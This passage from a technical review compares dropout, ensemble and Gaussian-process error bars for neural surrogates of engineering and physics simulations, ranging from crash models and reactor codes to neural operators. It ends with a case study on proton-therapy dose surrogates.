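It is also unclear whether all five runs come from the design range. Chavare gives the DP600 range as 1.4 to 2.6 mm, but the DP600 thicknesses in runs 5, 33 and 83 are 2.788, 2.773 and 2.618 mm. Swapping the labels of the two parts does not fully resolve this, because run 16 would then have a DP1000 thickness of 1.699 mm, below the stated minimum of 1.75 mm. An earlier test in the same paper, with a network that had no error bars, used a DP1000 thickness of 1.456 mm, for which the solver gave a peak of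 260 mm. If the stated range is right, runs 5, 33 and 83 were mild extrapolations. Both methods had their largest errors on these three runs. The ensemble's band was more than three times as wide on them as on the other two runs, while the dropout band was 3% narrower on average.

Concrete dropout replaces the choice of a dropout rate with the choice of a weight for the entropy term in its loss, which Chavare set to 0.001 by hand. The 25 learned rates started at 0.10 and ended between 0.078 and 0.143. The highest are mostly in the layers that feed the beam's geometry into the prediction, and Chavare infers that the model is least certain about geometry. A simpler explanation is that these layers add little and so tolerate more dropout, because the undeformed mesh is the same in all 90 simulations and its coordinates also enter the network as ordinary inputs.

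### Five hundred networks with the same error

Enlarging an ensemble beyond ten networks does not remove a bias that all of them share. In his doctoral dissertation, *Towards Uncertainty Quantification of Advanced Neural Network Models* (2026), Chavare trained 500 networks with identical settings on 650 simulations of a full-vehicle crash. The inputs were the thicknesses of 33 parts, and the output was the acceleration near the driver's feet over 120 milliseconds. For one held-out design, the predictions of just ten networks enclosed the solver's curve, but for another, part of the curve fell outside the range of all 500.

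Chavare trained a separate network to recognise familiar inputs, and it gave the second design one of the lower scores among his test cases. Part of the shared error may therefore come from having too few similar training runs, which is hard to avoid with 33 inputs and 650 simulations. The ensemble's disagreement still did not reveal the error.

### Fusion implosions

Anderson and colleagues had far more solver runs for the fusion surrogate they described in October 2020. They used 92,630 two-dimensional simulations from HYDRA, a solver that simulates experiments at the National Ignition Facility in California, where lasers compress a small capsule of hydrogen until its nuclei fuse. The simulations took hundreds of millions of processor-hours. Each had nine inputs and produced 28 numbers, such as the neutron yield, along with X-ray images. With nine inputs, even this many runs are equivalent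 to a grid with only three or four values per input, compared with about nine for Chavare's 85 runs with two inputs.

The surrogate has two parts. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it, reduces all the outputs of a simulation to 32 numbers. A second network, with dropout before each fully connected layer, predicts those 32 numbers from the nine inputs. To make a prediction with an error bar, Anderson and colleagues ran the second network 1,000 times with different dropout masks and passed each set of 32 numbers through the decoder, the half of the autoencoder that restores the original outputs.

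The first finding was that repeated training with an ordinary squared error gave very different error bars, even at the same dropout rate. The results became consistent only with the likelihood loss, which ties the spread to the size of the error. If the squared error scored only the average of many passes, it would not depend on their spread, so each training run could settle on a different one. An engineer who trains a dropout surrogate once with a squared error therefore cannot know whether retraining would give the same error bars.

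The compression matters because the likelihood loss treats the outputs as independent, but HYDRA's outputs are strongly correlated. For example, two of them measure the time of peak fusion, one from neutrons and one from X-rays, and should nearly agree. In the trial without dropout that produced the sample X-ray images, adding errors to these two times separately gave some combinations that HYDRA never produces. Adding errors to the 32 compressed numbers instead kept the two times consistent.

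Anderson and colleagues then trained ten networks with keep rates from 0.90 to 0.99, in steps of 0.01, and compared their calibration errors. None was perfectly calibrated, but the best, with a keep rate of 0.98 (a dropout rate of 2%), had coverage close to the stated level for all 32 compressed numbers. This is the most thorough calibration check of a dropout surrogate discussed here, because it covers many levels and many outputs. But it leaves out any error that the autoencoder introduces, so it doesn't guarantee good coverage for the neutron yield.

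Anderson and colleagues also report that the error bar was wider where training runs were sparse. They fixed eight inputs and varied the ninth, which scales the size of the target. The standard deviation of the predicted yield was about half as large for scale values between 1.0 and 1.1 as for values between 1.5 and 1.6, and the lower range contained about 1.75 times as many training runs. If the standard deviation shrank with the square root of the number of runs, the extra runs would reduce it by only a quarter. Something else must account for the rest, possibly that the yield is harder to predict for large targets and the likelihood loss widened the error bar there. The example is weak support for using dropout to decide where more simulations are needed, because it covers only one line through a nine-dimensional space and doesn't compare the error bar with the surrogate's actual error.

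### Reactor codes

Yaseen and Wu (2022), in *Quantification of Deep Neural Network Prediction Uncertainties*, compared dropout with deep ensembles and Bayesian neural networks on two reactor codes. The first, BISON, simulates nuclear fuel rods. The surrogate predicted the share of the gas produced in the fuel that escapes over time, given five uncertain physical parameters. One simulation takes 2.5 hours on 32 processors, so their 200 runs took about 16,000 processor-hours.

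Yaseen and Wu sampled the curve from each BISON run at 100 moments. They used principal component analysis, which describes a set of correlated curves by a few common shapes, and found that two shapes explained over 99.5% of the variance. Their networks therefore predict two numbers per run, and a linear formula converts these numbers and their uncertainties into a curve with an error bar. The error bar omits the variation that the two shapes do not capture. This is less than 0.5% of the variance, but its standard deviation can be up to 7% of the typical spread between curves. The omission could matter at sudden changes, such as the burst of gas that BISON predicts when the reactor power drops, because a few smooth shapes reproduce those least well.

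The second code, TRACE, simulates the flow of water and steam through a reactor. The data came from simulations of 86 experiments on a full-size fuel assembly, each with its own pressure, flow rate, power and inlet temperature. The surrogate predicted the fraction of the channel filled with steam at four heights.

Yaseen and Wu found all three methods reasonable. Error bars were generally smaller where the mean prediction was close to the test data, and the Bayesian networks usually gave wider ones than the other two methods. Each method needed a different architecture and different settings to do well, so the study did not compare the three methods' error bars on the same surrogate. The results also depended on the amount of training data.

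Wu and colleagues later found a different order when they used measurements from SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor, instead of solver runs. The networks predicted the neutron flux along a fuel assembly from the height and the position of the control rods. All three methods followed the measurements closely, but dropout now gave the widest bands, followed by the Bayesian network and then the ensemble. Wu and colleagues suggest that the ensemble may understate the uncertainty where the data vary strongly and that dropout may overstate it elsewhere. But they report no coverage, and width alone does not show which method is right. The measurements have a statistical error of about 7%, so even a perfect model would need a band of about 14% either side to contain 95% of new measurements.

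They also tested the methods on artificial data with a known spread, using ten random curves of 100 points each whose standard deviation grew from 0.1 at the edges to 1.0 in the middle. The dropout band had nearly the same width everywhere, while the ensemble's band followed the true spread closely. This example did not test Yaseen and Wu's 2022 expectation that dropout variance would be small where data are plentiful and large elsewhere, because the data were equally dense throughout and only the noise varied. Wu and colleagues describe each ensemble member as having an extra output for the noise level, which probably explains most of the ensemble's advantage, so the advantage would largely disappear for a deterministic solver.

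### Ship loads and wave turbulence

Guth, Mojahed and Sapsis (2023), in *Evaluation of machine learning architectures*, tested surrogates built on reduced-order models, which describe a complicated system with a handful of numbers. In their first problem, the inputs were up to ten coefficients describing a passage of rough sea, and the output was the leading component of the bending load on a ship's hull. The simulation starts each passage with random waves, so its results are partly random. With ten inputs, they trained the surrogates on 2,000 simulations and tested them on 1,000 others.

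Calibration was judged from the distribution of standardized residuals. A Gaussian process was well calibrated, as were a dropout network and an ensemble that each had an output for the noise. An ensemble without that output understated its errors, as did a Bayesian neural network. Since the ensemble with a noise output was well calibrated, these results don't favour dropout over ensembles, though they are sometimes taken to.

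The width of the error bars depended on the dropout rate. At 25% there were too many large residuals, so the error bars were too narrow. At 75% they were too wide, and 50% came closest to the ideal. Guth and colleagues chose the rate on the same ten-input ship problem they then used to compare the methods, which gives dropout some advantage there.

Guth and colleagues' second problem was a noise-free, one-dimensional model of wave turbulence. The surrogate had to predict the height of the most extreme wave from up to 20 numbers describing the starting state. With 20 inputs, 10,000 training runs and 90,000 held-out runs, the dropout network had the smallest error bars of the methods tested, but they also understated its large errors the most. This is a serious weakness here, because engineers most need to predict the rare extreme waves. They nevertheless recommend dropout with a rate of 50%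 for problems with many inputs, and Gaussian processes for problems with few.

### Stable orbits in the Large Hadron Collider

Protons in a circular accelerator stay on stable orbits only if they start close enough to the centre of the beam. Physicists call the size of this stable region the dynamic aperture and compute it by tracking simulated protons for up to a million turns, equivalent to 89 seconds of operation at the Large Hadron Collider. Montanari, Appleby and colleagues trained a surrogate on 10,655 settings of the collider and tested several ways to estimate its error (*Machine Learning Techniques for Uncertainty Estimation in Dynamic Aperture Prediction*, 2025).

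They started from the dropout setting of their earlier work and searched all 63 combinations of six possible places for dropout, with rates from 0.000001 to 0.5. From nearly 700 candidates, they kept the one whose uncertainty correlated best with the true error and the one whose uncertainty was closest in size to that error on a logarithmic scale. Each estimate used 128 passes. For comparison, they trained an ensemble of 128 networks, each on a different random half of the training data.

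| Method | Coverage of 68% interval | Coverage of 90% interval | Coverage of 95% interval | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, original setting | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.381 |
| Dropout, best correlation | 67.1% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 0.581 |
| Dropout, closest in size | 37.1% | 55.3% | 62.4% | 0.579 |
| Ensemble of 128 | 60.8% | 79.5% | 84.9% | 0.518 |

The original setting covered 0.3% at all three levels, so its error bars must have been far too small, but they still carried some information about which predictions were worse. The two tuned versions have dropout rates that differ by a factor of ten, and their coverage of the 95% interval differs by 28 percentage points, but their error bars correlate almost equally with the error. Changing the dropout settings changed the size of the error bars much more than their order.

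These results benefit from a choice among hundreds of candidate dropout configurations, while the ensemble had only one. The test data may also overlap with the training data. Each collider setting yields 836 data points, for 44 directions and 19 numbers of turns, and rescaling for different beam sizes multiplies them further. Montanari and colleagues describe setting aside 10% of the resulting 50 million points for testing. If they split the points at random at that stage, points from the same collider setting would appear in both the training and test data. The test would then measure how well the surrogate fills in missing points for known settings, which is easier than predicting a new one.

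### Why the studies disagree about ensembles

Dropout did worse than ensembles in *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026), which tested networks that map one whole physical field to another. The intervals were meant to cover 90% of the solver's values. Dropout intervals covered 18.3% at a dropout rate of 0.01 and 42.8% at 0.20, while ensemble intervals covered 52.1% with two networks and 72.4% with seven. Raising the dropout rate from 0.05 to 0.20 also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 96.6% to 94.1%.

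| Study | Target | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chavare, bumper beam | 95% | 100% | 42.2% (10 networks) |
| *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* | 90% | 18.3–42.8%, depending on the rate | 52.1–72.4% (2–7 networks) |
| Montanari and colleagues, collider | 95% | 0.3% untuned, 62.4–90.5% tuned | 84.9% (128 networks) |

All the ensembles in the table have bands that contain too few of the true values, while dropout bands contain anywhere from almost none to all of them. The width of an ensemble's band depends on how much its members' predictions vary with random starts and training data, and doesn't reflect bias the members share. An ensemble whose members train well is therefore likely to be overconfident. The width of a dropout band depends mainly on the dropout rate and where in the network dropout acts. A user can widen it enough to cover the shared bias, but this usually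 makes predictions less accurate. Chavare's dropout network had nearly twice the error of a typical ensemble member.

A dropout rate that works for one surrogate may fail for another. Rates of about 0.1 gave full coverage on the bumper beam but only 31.2% for the neural operators, where the target was 90%. When dropout covers the solver's values and an ensemble does not, it may be only because the dropout rate happened to produce a wide band.

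Band width does not fully explain the differences in coverage. In the neural-operator study, dropout at a rate of 0.20 and an ensemble of three networks had nearly the same average standard deviation, 0.031 and 0.029, but dropout covered 42.8% and the ensemble 61.7%. Part of the difference comes from the ensemble's smaller errors, and the ensemble may also have put its wider bands where errors were larger. The two studies that allow a comparison of ranking give opposite results. On the bumper beam, the rank correlation was 0.7 for the ensemble and 0.2 for dropout, but this comparison rests on five runs and one badly trained network. On the collider, the correlation was 0.58 for dropout and 0.52 for the ensemble, but dropout was tuned by a search and the ensemble was not.

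Montanari and colleagues also combined dropout with the ensemble, running 128 dropout passes through each of 128 networks to get 16,384 predictions per input. The better-calibrated combination's 95% intervals had 88.7% coverage, slightly less than tuned dropout alone, and its uncertainty had a correlation of 0.557 with the error. They infer that dropout and the ensemble may capture much the same aspects of the model's behaviour, so that using both adds little.

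## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Most of the held-out runs described so far came from the same input range as the training runs. In use, a surrogate also receives inputs from outside that range, such as a new body style. Its errors are usually largest there, and the engineer has the fewest solver runs to check it against. In most of the tests below, the dropout error bar grew less than the error did, although several comparisons put dropout at a disadvantage.

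### Vortices, a plain flow and random noise

Some flow simulations follow individual molecules in a small region and treat the rest of the flow as a continuous fluid. In *Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ebert, Catalan Aragall and colleagues (2026) built a surrogate for the slow molecular part and compared five ways to estimate the uncertainty of its predictions. An autoencoder compresses and restores the velocity field, and a second network predicts how the compressed field changes over time.

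They trained the surrogate on the flow behind a cylinder, where vortices form and drift downstream, then tested it on three kinds of unfamiliar data. The first came from a distant region of the same flow, where the vortices are decaying. The second was Couette flow, the steady flow between two parallel plates, in which velocity changes linearly from one plate to the other. The third was random noise with values in a similar range. For each method, they averaged the uncertainty over the field and used AUROC to measure how well this average distinguished the unfamiliar data from held-out vortex data.

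| Method | Distant region | Couette flow | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.610 | 0.550 | 0.649 |
| Ensemble of six networks | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian process | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Evidential network | 0.615 | 0.718 | 0.783 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.485 | 0.004 | 0.683 |

An evidential network outputs the parameters of a probability distribution in a single pass, and the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian distribution around the trained weights. Dropout did little better than chance at flagging inputs unlike the training data, even when the inputs were noise. Each data set contained five simulation runs. If each run counts as one independent sample, the AUROC of random scores has a standard error of about 0.19, so none of dropout's three AUROCs is clearly different from 0.5.

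Ebert and colleagues used a dropout rate of only 0.001 in three layers, because their search found that this rate did not noticeably harm accuracy. By the formula for the two-weight surrogate, the standard deviation at this rate is about a tenth of that at a rate of 0.1. In a layer of 256 units, the size of their surrogate's compressed field, 77% of passes would drop no units.

Ebert and colleagues think dropout probably scored poorly because the dropout rate was low. The low rate explains the small error bars, but small error bars alone do not lower the AUROC, which depends only on how the inputs are ranked. Retraining the network at a higher rate would change its weights and might improve the ranking, but the published scores do not include a network retrained this way.

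The comparison with the Gaussian process is also uneven. Ebert and colleagues chose its settings to separate the unfamiliar data as clearly as possible, but chose the dropout rate for accuracy. The ensemble is a fairer comparison because it had no such tuning.

These scores are for the autoencoder alone. Ebert and colleagues did not test dropout on the full surrogate, which adds a network that predicts changes over time. On the full surrogate, the Gaussian process still scored 1.000 on all three data sets, but the ensemble's scores fell to 0.541, 0.574 and 0.720. The researchers had trained every copy of the second network on the output of the same autoencoder, so the copies were not matched to the other autoencoders in the ensemble.

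### An unfamiliar input can have a small error

Couette flow is unlike the surrogate's training data, but it is also much simpler than a trail of vortices, so the autoencoder may reconstruct it well. Ebert and colleagues accept that failing to flag it is not necessarily a fault, and that a Gaussian process may flag flows the surrogate handles correctly. The Laplace approximation's AUROC of 0.004 means that it almost always assigned lower uncertainty to Couette flow than to the vortices. That ranking is useless for recognising unfamiliar inputs, but it would be correct if the surrogate's errors on Couette flow were smaller. The AUROC values don't show whether they were, and the correlations between uncertainty and error are in the code repository, not the paper.

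Suppose a surrogate makes 100 predictions on familiar inputs, 10 of them bad, and 100 on unfamiliar inputs, 30 of them bad. A flag that fires on every unfamiliar input and no familiar one has an AUROC of 1 for recognising unfamiliar inputs. It catches 30 of the 40 bad predictions, misses 10 and sends 70 good ones back to the solver. Its AUROC for separating bad predictions from good ones is only 0.66.

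The test for unfamiliar inputs has another weakness when the network also predicts noise. NVIDIA warns that the noise term often responds to unfamiliar inputs too and can provide most of the signal. A good score for total uncertainty therefore does not show that the dropout variance contributed to it.

### Just outside the training range

In earlier work, Mouli, Maddix and colleagues (2024), in *Using Uncertainty Quantification to Characterize and Improve Out-of-Domain Learning for PDEs*, compared the uncertainty with the error itself. They used Fourier neural operators, a type of neural operator that processes a field partly through its frequency components, and trained each on 400 solutions of an equation. One was the heat equation,

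$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = k\,\frac{\partial^2 u}{\partial x^2}$$

where $u$ is the temperature and the diffusivity $k$ sets how fast heat spreads. The training runs had $k$ between 1 and 5, and the test runs went up to 8. The other equations described flow through porous media, a moving front, a shape carried along at constant speed, and steady pressure in porous ground. The methods included Monte Carlo dropout with 10 masks, an ensemble of 10 networks and a Laplace approximation for the last layer.

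Their main metric, n-MeRCI, first multiplies all the standard deviations by a factor $\tau$, chosen so that 95% of the errors fall within $\tau\sigma_i$. It then compares the average width with the mean absolute error (MAE):

$$\text{n-MeRCI} = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \tau\sigma_i - \text{MAE}}{\max_i|\hat u_i-u_i| - \text{MAE}}$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the prediction and $u_i$ the solver's value. A score near 0 means the uncertainty follows the error closely, and a score near 1 or above means the two are unrelated. The table gives the results for the heat equation, with squared errors in millionths.

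| Diffusivity $k$ | Dropout squared error | Dropout n-MeRCI | Ensemble squared error | Ensemble n-MeRCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 (training range) | 3.6 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| 5–6 | 5.1 | 0.90 | 2.3 | 0.02 |
| 6–7 | 39 | 0.90 | 24 | 0.03 |
| 7–8 | 170 | 0.86 | 110 | 0.03 |

The dropout uncertainty stopped tracking the error as soon as $k$ left the training range. For $k$ between 5 and 6, the root-mean-square error was only 19% larger than in the training range, but n-MeRCI rose from 0.16 to 0.90. Multiplying the uncertainties by a larger constant would not help, because the metric already rescales them. With only 10 masks, each standard deviation has a sampling error of roughly 25%, but this was equally true in the training range, so it does not explain the rise alone.

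Dropout had a worse n-MeRCI than the ensemble in all 18 tests outside the training range, scoring between 0.54 and 1.18 compared with 0.02 to 0.45 for the ensemble (lower is better). In the pressure problem, the errors were largest in the centre of the region, but the dropout uncertainty was largest near the boundary. When the network had to predict the position of a sharp front, dropout gave very low uncertainty despite large errors near the front.

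The ensemble's uncertainty tracked its errors better than dropout's did, but its error bars were also the wrong size. On the heat equation, its calibration error (0 is ideal) rose from 0.13 in the training range to 0.37 for $k$ between 5 and 6, where dropout's was 0.25. Dropout also predicted the fastest-moving fronts more accurately than the ensemble. Mouli and colleagues tried only two dropout rates, 0.1 and 0.25, and picked between them by accuracy in the training range, so they did not tune dropout for good error bars outside that range.

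One explanation for the ensemble's advantage over dropout is the variety among its members. Many different networks can fit the training runs almost perfectly but disagree on other inputs. Inside the training range, the members' inner layers produced quite different values, but their last layers turned these into nearly the same answer. Outside that range, the last layers no longer did this, so the members' predictions differed. The networks sampled by dropout share one set of weights, so they probably make similar errors.

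Mouli and colleagues tested this explanation by building a single network with ten output layers and a training loss that rewards those layers for having different weights. Without the reward, the network's uncertainty tracked its errors much less closely than the ensemble's did, but with a strong reward it tracked them about as closely.

Misplaced error bars can also make a prediction worse if they are used to correct it. Mouli and colleagues adjusted predictions that violated a conservation law, making the largest changes where the variance was highest. In the moving-front problem, the Laplace approximation led to changes where the prediction was already accurate, while the actual error elsewhere along the line remained.

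### Measuring distance

Prakash and Klasky (2026), in *Structure-preserving variational neural fields*, argue that none of the usual methods for neural operators measures how far a new input is from the training inputs. Disagreement within an ensemble may track the error on some unfamiliar inputs, as it did for Mouli and colleagues, but it doesn't measure that distance. Prakash and Klasky prefer Gaussian processes, whose variance depends on distance, and base their own method on that idea.

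NVIDIA trained a network with a Gaussian process as its last layer to predict the air pressure over cars, using only fastbacks, and then applied it to notchbacks and estates. The uncertainty stayed near its usual level on the notchback, which is closest in shape to a fastback, and was highest on the estate's extended roof and tailgate. The figure shows the uncertainty but not the error, so it is stronger evidence that the uncertainty can flag an unfamiliar shape than that it can flag a bad prediction.

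A Gaussian process on top of a neural network can lose this ability too. It measures distances between the features the network computes, so it can't use information the network discards. NVIDIA gives the example of scaling every feature vector to the same length before passing it to the Gaussian process. Unfamiliar inputs often produce vectors of unusual length, so this scaling may make all inputs look equally familiar.

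### Dropout in the first layer only

Where dropout acts in the network also matters. In *Structure-Aware Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification for Neural Operator PDE Surrogates*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) divide a neural operator into a small first layer that turns the input at each point into a longer list of features, a large middle part that does most of the calculation, and a last layer that converts the result into the output. They compared dropout before every linear layer with dropout on only the first layer's features, keeping the rest of the network fixed. They also tested a variant that replaced dropout with Gaussian noise of the same variance.

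One test used Darcy flow, which describes the steady pressure $u$ in porous ground of permeability $a$:

$$-\nabla\cdot(a\nabla u) = 1$$

In one test, the permeability jumped between values, and neural operators tend to make their largest errors near such jumps. This test used 1,000 solutions for training and 100 for testing. The other test was to predict air pressure and velocity around cars. It used 889 simulations, 100 of which had shapes not used in training. In both tests, the width of the band was the standard deviation multiplied by a constant fitted on held-out data.

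| Test | Method | Coverage | Average band half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darcy flow | Dropout throughout | 99.0% | 2.34 |
| Darcy flow | First-layer dropout | 99.9% | 2.73 |
| Darcy flow | First-layer Gaussian noise | 99.7% | 2.03 |
| Darcy flow | Deep ensemble | 99.8% | 1.73 |
| Cars | Dropout throughout | 77.6% | 19.1 |
| Cars | First-layer dropout | 95.1% | 17.7 |
| Cars | First-layer Gaussian noise | 91.6% | 17.5 |

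On the cars, dropout throughout the network gave wider bands than first-layer dropout but still missed the solver's values far more often, so its bands must have been wide where the errors were small and too narrow where they were large. Song and colleagues describe these bands as smeared over the car body, without the local pattern of the errors. For the velocity, the first-layer bands were about half as wide as those from dropout throughout the network and had slightly better coverage.

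Dropout throughout the network also shifted the mean prediction. Dividing the surviving units by $1-p$ preserves the average input to the next layer, but not the average output if that layer is non-linear. Suppose a unit has the value 1, the dropout rate $p$ is 0.1 and the next operation squares the value. The result is $1/0.9^2 = 1.23$ in 90% of passes and 0 in the rest, which averages 1.11 instead of 1. Such shifts can add up over many layers. The weights can adjust to them during training with dropout, but Song and colleagues add their first-layer noise to a trained network without retraining it. If they treated ordinary dropout the same way, that would explain part of its bias.

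The bands from ordinary dropout needed a new multiplier for each dropout rate and number of passes, while a single multiplier worked for first-layer dropout at every setting tested. Higher dropout rates made ordinary dropout's predictions more biased and lowered their coverage, and increasing the number of passes to 10,000 did not help.

The results for Darcy flow are less favourable to the new method. The first-layer dropout bands were wider than those of both ordinary dropout and the ensemble, although Song and colleagues say that their approach gives tighter bands. Only the Gaussian version had narrower bands than ordinary dropout. Where the ordinary dropout band missed the solver's value, its average half-width was 0.93, compared with 2.35 where it covered the value. Narrow bands always miss more often, but for the ensemble the two figures were much closer, at 1.55 and 1.73.

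The first layer holds only 128 of the 1.2 million weights in one of the two networks tested and 0.6% of the weights in the other, so an error bar from this layer is hard to read as uncertainty about all the weights. It measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the features computed from the input. This response may often be larger where the surrogate is wrong, but it does not depend on the distance from the training shapes. The new cars came from the same collection as the training cars and had the same wind speed, so the shift was mild. Song and colleagues warn that their bands may lose their coverage under a severe shift.

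### Errors that build up over many steps

In a rollout, a surrogate simulates a process one time step at a time and uses each prediction as the next input. Even if the starting state resembles the training data, the surrogate soon receives inputs that contain its own errors. Coscia, Welling and colleagues (2025) point out in *BARNN* that these errors shift the inputs slightly away from the training data at each step.

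Let $e_n$ be the error after $n$ steps and $\varepsilon$ the largest error that the surrogate makes in one step from a correct state. If one surrogate step enlarges a difference between two states by a factor of at most $L$, then

$$e_{n+1} \le L\,e_n + \varepsilon, \qquad e_n \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^n-1}{L-1}$$

for $L \ne 1$, starting from a correct state. With a one-step error of 0.1%, the bound after 200 steps is 4.9% for $L = 0.98$, 20% for $L = 1$ and 257% for $L = 1.02$. *Stable by Construction* (2026) derives the same three kinds of growth for step-by-step predictors in general. The bound stays limited for a factor below 1, grows linearly at 1 and can grow geometrically above it.

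Good accuracy over a few steps is weak evidence of accuracy over a long rollout. *HERO* (2026) compared three versions of a Fourier neural operator over 200 steps. Their errors were similar at first but very different later. Training the network on its own outputs delayed some of the error growth but did not stop it.

The spread of dropout predictions over a rollout depends on whether the masks change between steps. Suppose $L = 1$ and each step adds a bias $b$ shared by all the sampled networks, plus a deviation that depends on the mask and has standard deviation $s$. If a rollout keeps one mask throughout, its deviation repeats at every step, and the spread after $n$ steps is $ns$. If it draws a fresh mask at each step, the deviations partly cancel, and the spread is only $\sqrt{n}\,s$. With $b$ and $s$ both 0.1 mm, the error after 100 steps is 10 mm, while the dropout standard deviation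 is 10 mm with one mask and 1 mm with fresh masks. Standard dropout layers draw a fresh mask every time the network runs, so a user who wants one mask per rollout has to fix it explicitly.

Coscia and colleagues developed a version of dropout for rollouts. It multiplies the weights by Gaussian noise instead of switching units off, and a small extra network sets each layer's noise strength from the current state. They report more accurate uncertainties than with an earlier method whose weights do not change over time. For solvers of physical equations, their loss amounts to the usual one-step squared error plus a penalty on the weight distribution. It does not include a comparison of the spread with the errors accumulated over a long rollout.

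Diffusion models, which generate possible outputs by gradually removing random noise, have had some success with rollouts. *DiffusionRollout* (2026) uses the standard deviation of several generated samples, which correlated strongly with the actual error, to decide how many predicted steps to keep before predicting again. In *Generative Neural Operators through Diffusion Last Layer*, Park, Zhou and colleagues (2026) added a small diffusion model to the end of a neural operator, and they report more stable rollouts and useful uncertainty estimates as errors compound. On a deterministic problem, the samples should all agree, so any remaining spread comes from limited data or imperfect training. Park and colleagues call this a heuristic indication, not a guarantee of calibration. This reasoning also does not carry over to dropout, whose spread comes from masks rather than a learned distribution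 of outputs.

### Two software failures without an error message

Two failures can make the dropout error bar vanish on any input, whether or not it resembles the training data. NVIDIA's documentation describes both for its concrete dropout layers. One of them, caused by evaluation mode, also affects ordinary dropout.

One mistake is forgetting to turn dropout back on after putting the network into evaluation mode, which makes the standard deviation across repeated predictions zero. Putting the whole network back into training mode is unsafe because some other layers, such as batch normalisation, also behave differently in that mode. NVIDIA's instructions are to put the network into evaluation mode and then switch only the dropout layers back to training mode.

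The other failure occurs during training. The entropy term in the concrete dropout loss keeps the learned rates from falling to zero, but NVIDIA's training code turns this term off by default by setting its weight to zero. The recommended weights lie between 0.00001 and 0.001. A user who switches on concrete dropout without changing this weight may get rates close to zero. The error bars are then tiny but not zero, so they can look like those of a very accurate surrogate. Learned rates did collapse in the pendulum networks of Caldeira and Nord. NVIDIA advises logging the learned rates.

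Both failures disable the flag. A standard deviation of zero never exceeds the 5 mm threshold, so no prediction is flagged and every bad one is used.

### Why a wrong prediction gets a small error bar

The causes differ in whether one multiplier, fitted on held-out runs, can repair the error bars.

| Cause | Example | Can one multiplier repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout is switched off, or the learned rates have collapsed | NVIDIA's warnings, the pendulum networks | No, because there is little or no spread to enlarge |
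| The dropout rate is very low | The autoencoder of Ebert and colleagues | It can correct the size but not the ranking |
| The sampled networks extrapolate in similar ways | The heat equation beyond $k = 5$ | No, because the uncertainty no longer follows the error |
| Dropout shifts the mean prediction | Dropout throughout a neural operator | It can widen the band, but the prediction stays biased |
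| Errors accumulate faster than the spread | A rollout with a fresh mask at each step | Only for one length of rollout |

Checking for identical passes and logging the dropout rates detects a software failure without any solver runs. If the dropout rate is too low, errors on ordinary held-out runs are far larger than the predicted standard deviations (a z-RMS far above 1). Those runs can miss cases where the dropout passes all extrapolate similarly, as happened for the heat equation, where dropout scored well throughout the training range. Detecting this problem requires solver runs on inputs outside that range, and detecting accumulated error requires solver runs as long as the surrogate's intended rollouts.

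## Case study: surrogates for radiation dose

Proton therapy combines most of the difficulties discussed so far. The reference solver is slow and slightly noisy, the output is a large field, and the most important number, the depth at which the dose stops, depends on fine detail. Pim and Pryer tried dropout error bars on this problem in seven experiments, but compared them with the surrogate's actual errors at very few inputs.

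### A dose with a sharp edge

A proton loses energy $E$ along its path $\ell$ at a rate that physicists call the stopping power:

$$-\frac{dE}{d\ell} = S(E)$$

The stopping power rises as the proton slows down, so the proton gives up much of its energy just before it stops. A proton beam therefore deposits a moderate dose on the way in, a sharp maximum called the Bragg peak near the end of its path, and almost nothing beyond. The Bragg–Kleeman rule approximates the range, the depth the protons reach, as

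$$R = \frac{\alpha E^p}{\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the density relative to water. With the average values that Pim and Pryer use for water, $\alpha = 0.00246$ and $p = 1.75$ (energy in MeV, range in cm), protons of 130 MeV travel 12.3 cm. Each extra MeV adds about 1.7 mm.

The steep far edge lets clinicians treat a tumour and spare an organ just behind it, but it also turns small errors in depth into large errors in dose. If the dose at that edge falls by 15% of its maximum per millimetre, a surrogate that places the edge 2 mm too deep is wrong by 30% of the maximum dose there, even if it is accurate to 1% everywhere in front of the peak.

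Treatment teams already allow for uncertainty in the peak's position. They add margins around the tumour and avoid aiming a single beam straight at a critical organ. *Proton Radiobiology* puts this uncertainty at about 3% of the range, which is 3.7 mm at a depth of 12.3 cm. *Effects of the Bragg peak degradation due to lung tissue* lists typical contributions of 0.3 mm from measurements in water, 0.7 mm from positioning the patient, and 2 mm from the difference between ordinary planning software and a particle simulation. A surrogate of the particle simulation is meant to remove the 2 mm contribution, so its own range error has to be well below 2 mm.

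Liu, Sun and colleagues examined how range errors of 3.5% affect existing treatment plans in *Dosimetric impact of range uncertainty in passive scattering proton therapy*. The maximum dose to critical organs changed little in most brain patients, but occasionally it changed by more than 5%. An error bar is useful here only if it identifies those few cases.

### The network and its two variances

Pim and Pryer's surrogate takes a few numbers, such as the beam energy and the position of a bone, and returns a whole dose curve or dose map. It has three ordinary hidden layers and three dropout layers, each 512 units wide, with a dropout rate of 0.05. On average, about 26 units in each dropout layer lose their input from the previous layer on each pass.

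The total variance has one part from dropout and another from uncertain inputs, and only the dropout part concerns the surrogate's errors. In Pim and Pryer's published prediction procedure, however, each dropout pass draws a new input, so the resulting variance is the sum of both parts. It is large wherever the dose is sensitive to density or beam energy, even if the surrogate is accurate there. Pim and Pryer separate the two parts in some experiments but not all.

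### One dimension, 1,000 cases

The first test used a simplified transport model whose dose curves can be computed exactly. The beam enters 20 cm of water, and the four inputs are $\alpha$, $p$, the density and the beam energy. Pim and Pryer drew 1,000 training cases from normal distributions. The beam energy had a mean of 130 MeV and a standard deviation of 5 MeV.

One network predicted the range and another predicted the shape of the curve up to that range, because averaging curves whose peaks lie at different depths would blur the far edge. The shape network's predictions were within 1% of the exact curve except near the far edge. Its error bar was narrow before the peak, widened around it and narrowed again at the far edge. The largest errors were also near the peak.

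Because separate networks predict range and shape, the shape network's error bar excludes range error, which is the error that moves the dose onto healthy tissue. Calculating the dose at a given depth requires combining both networks, and the range network's uncertainty dominates at the edge.

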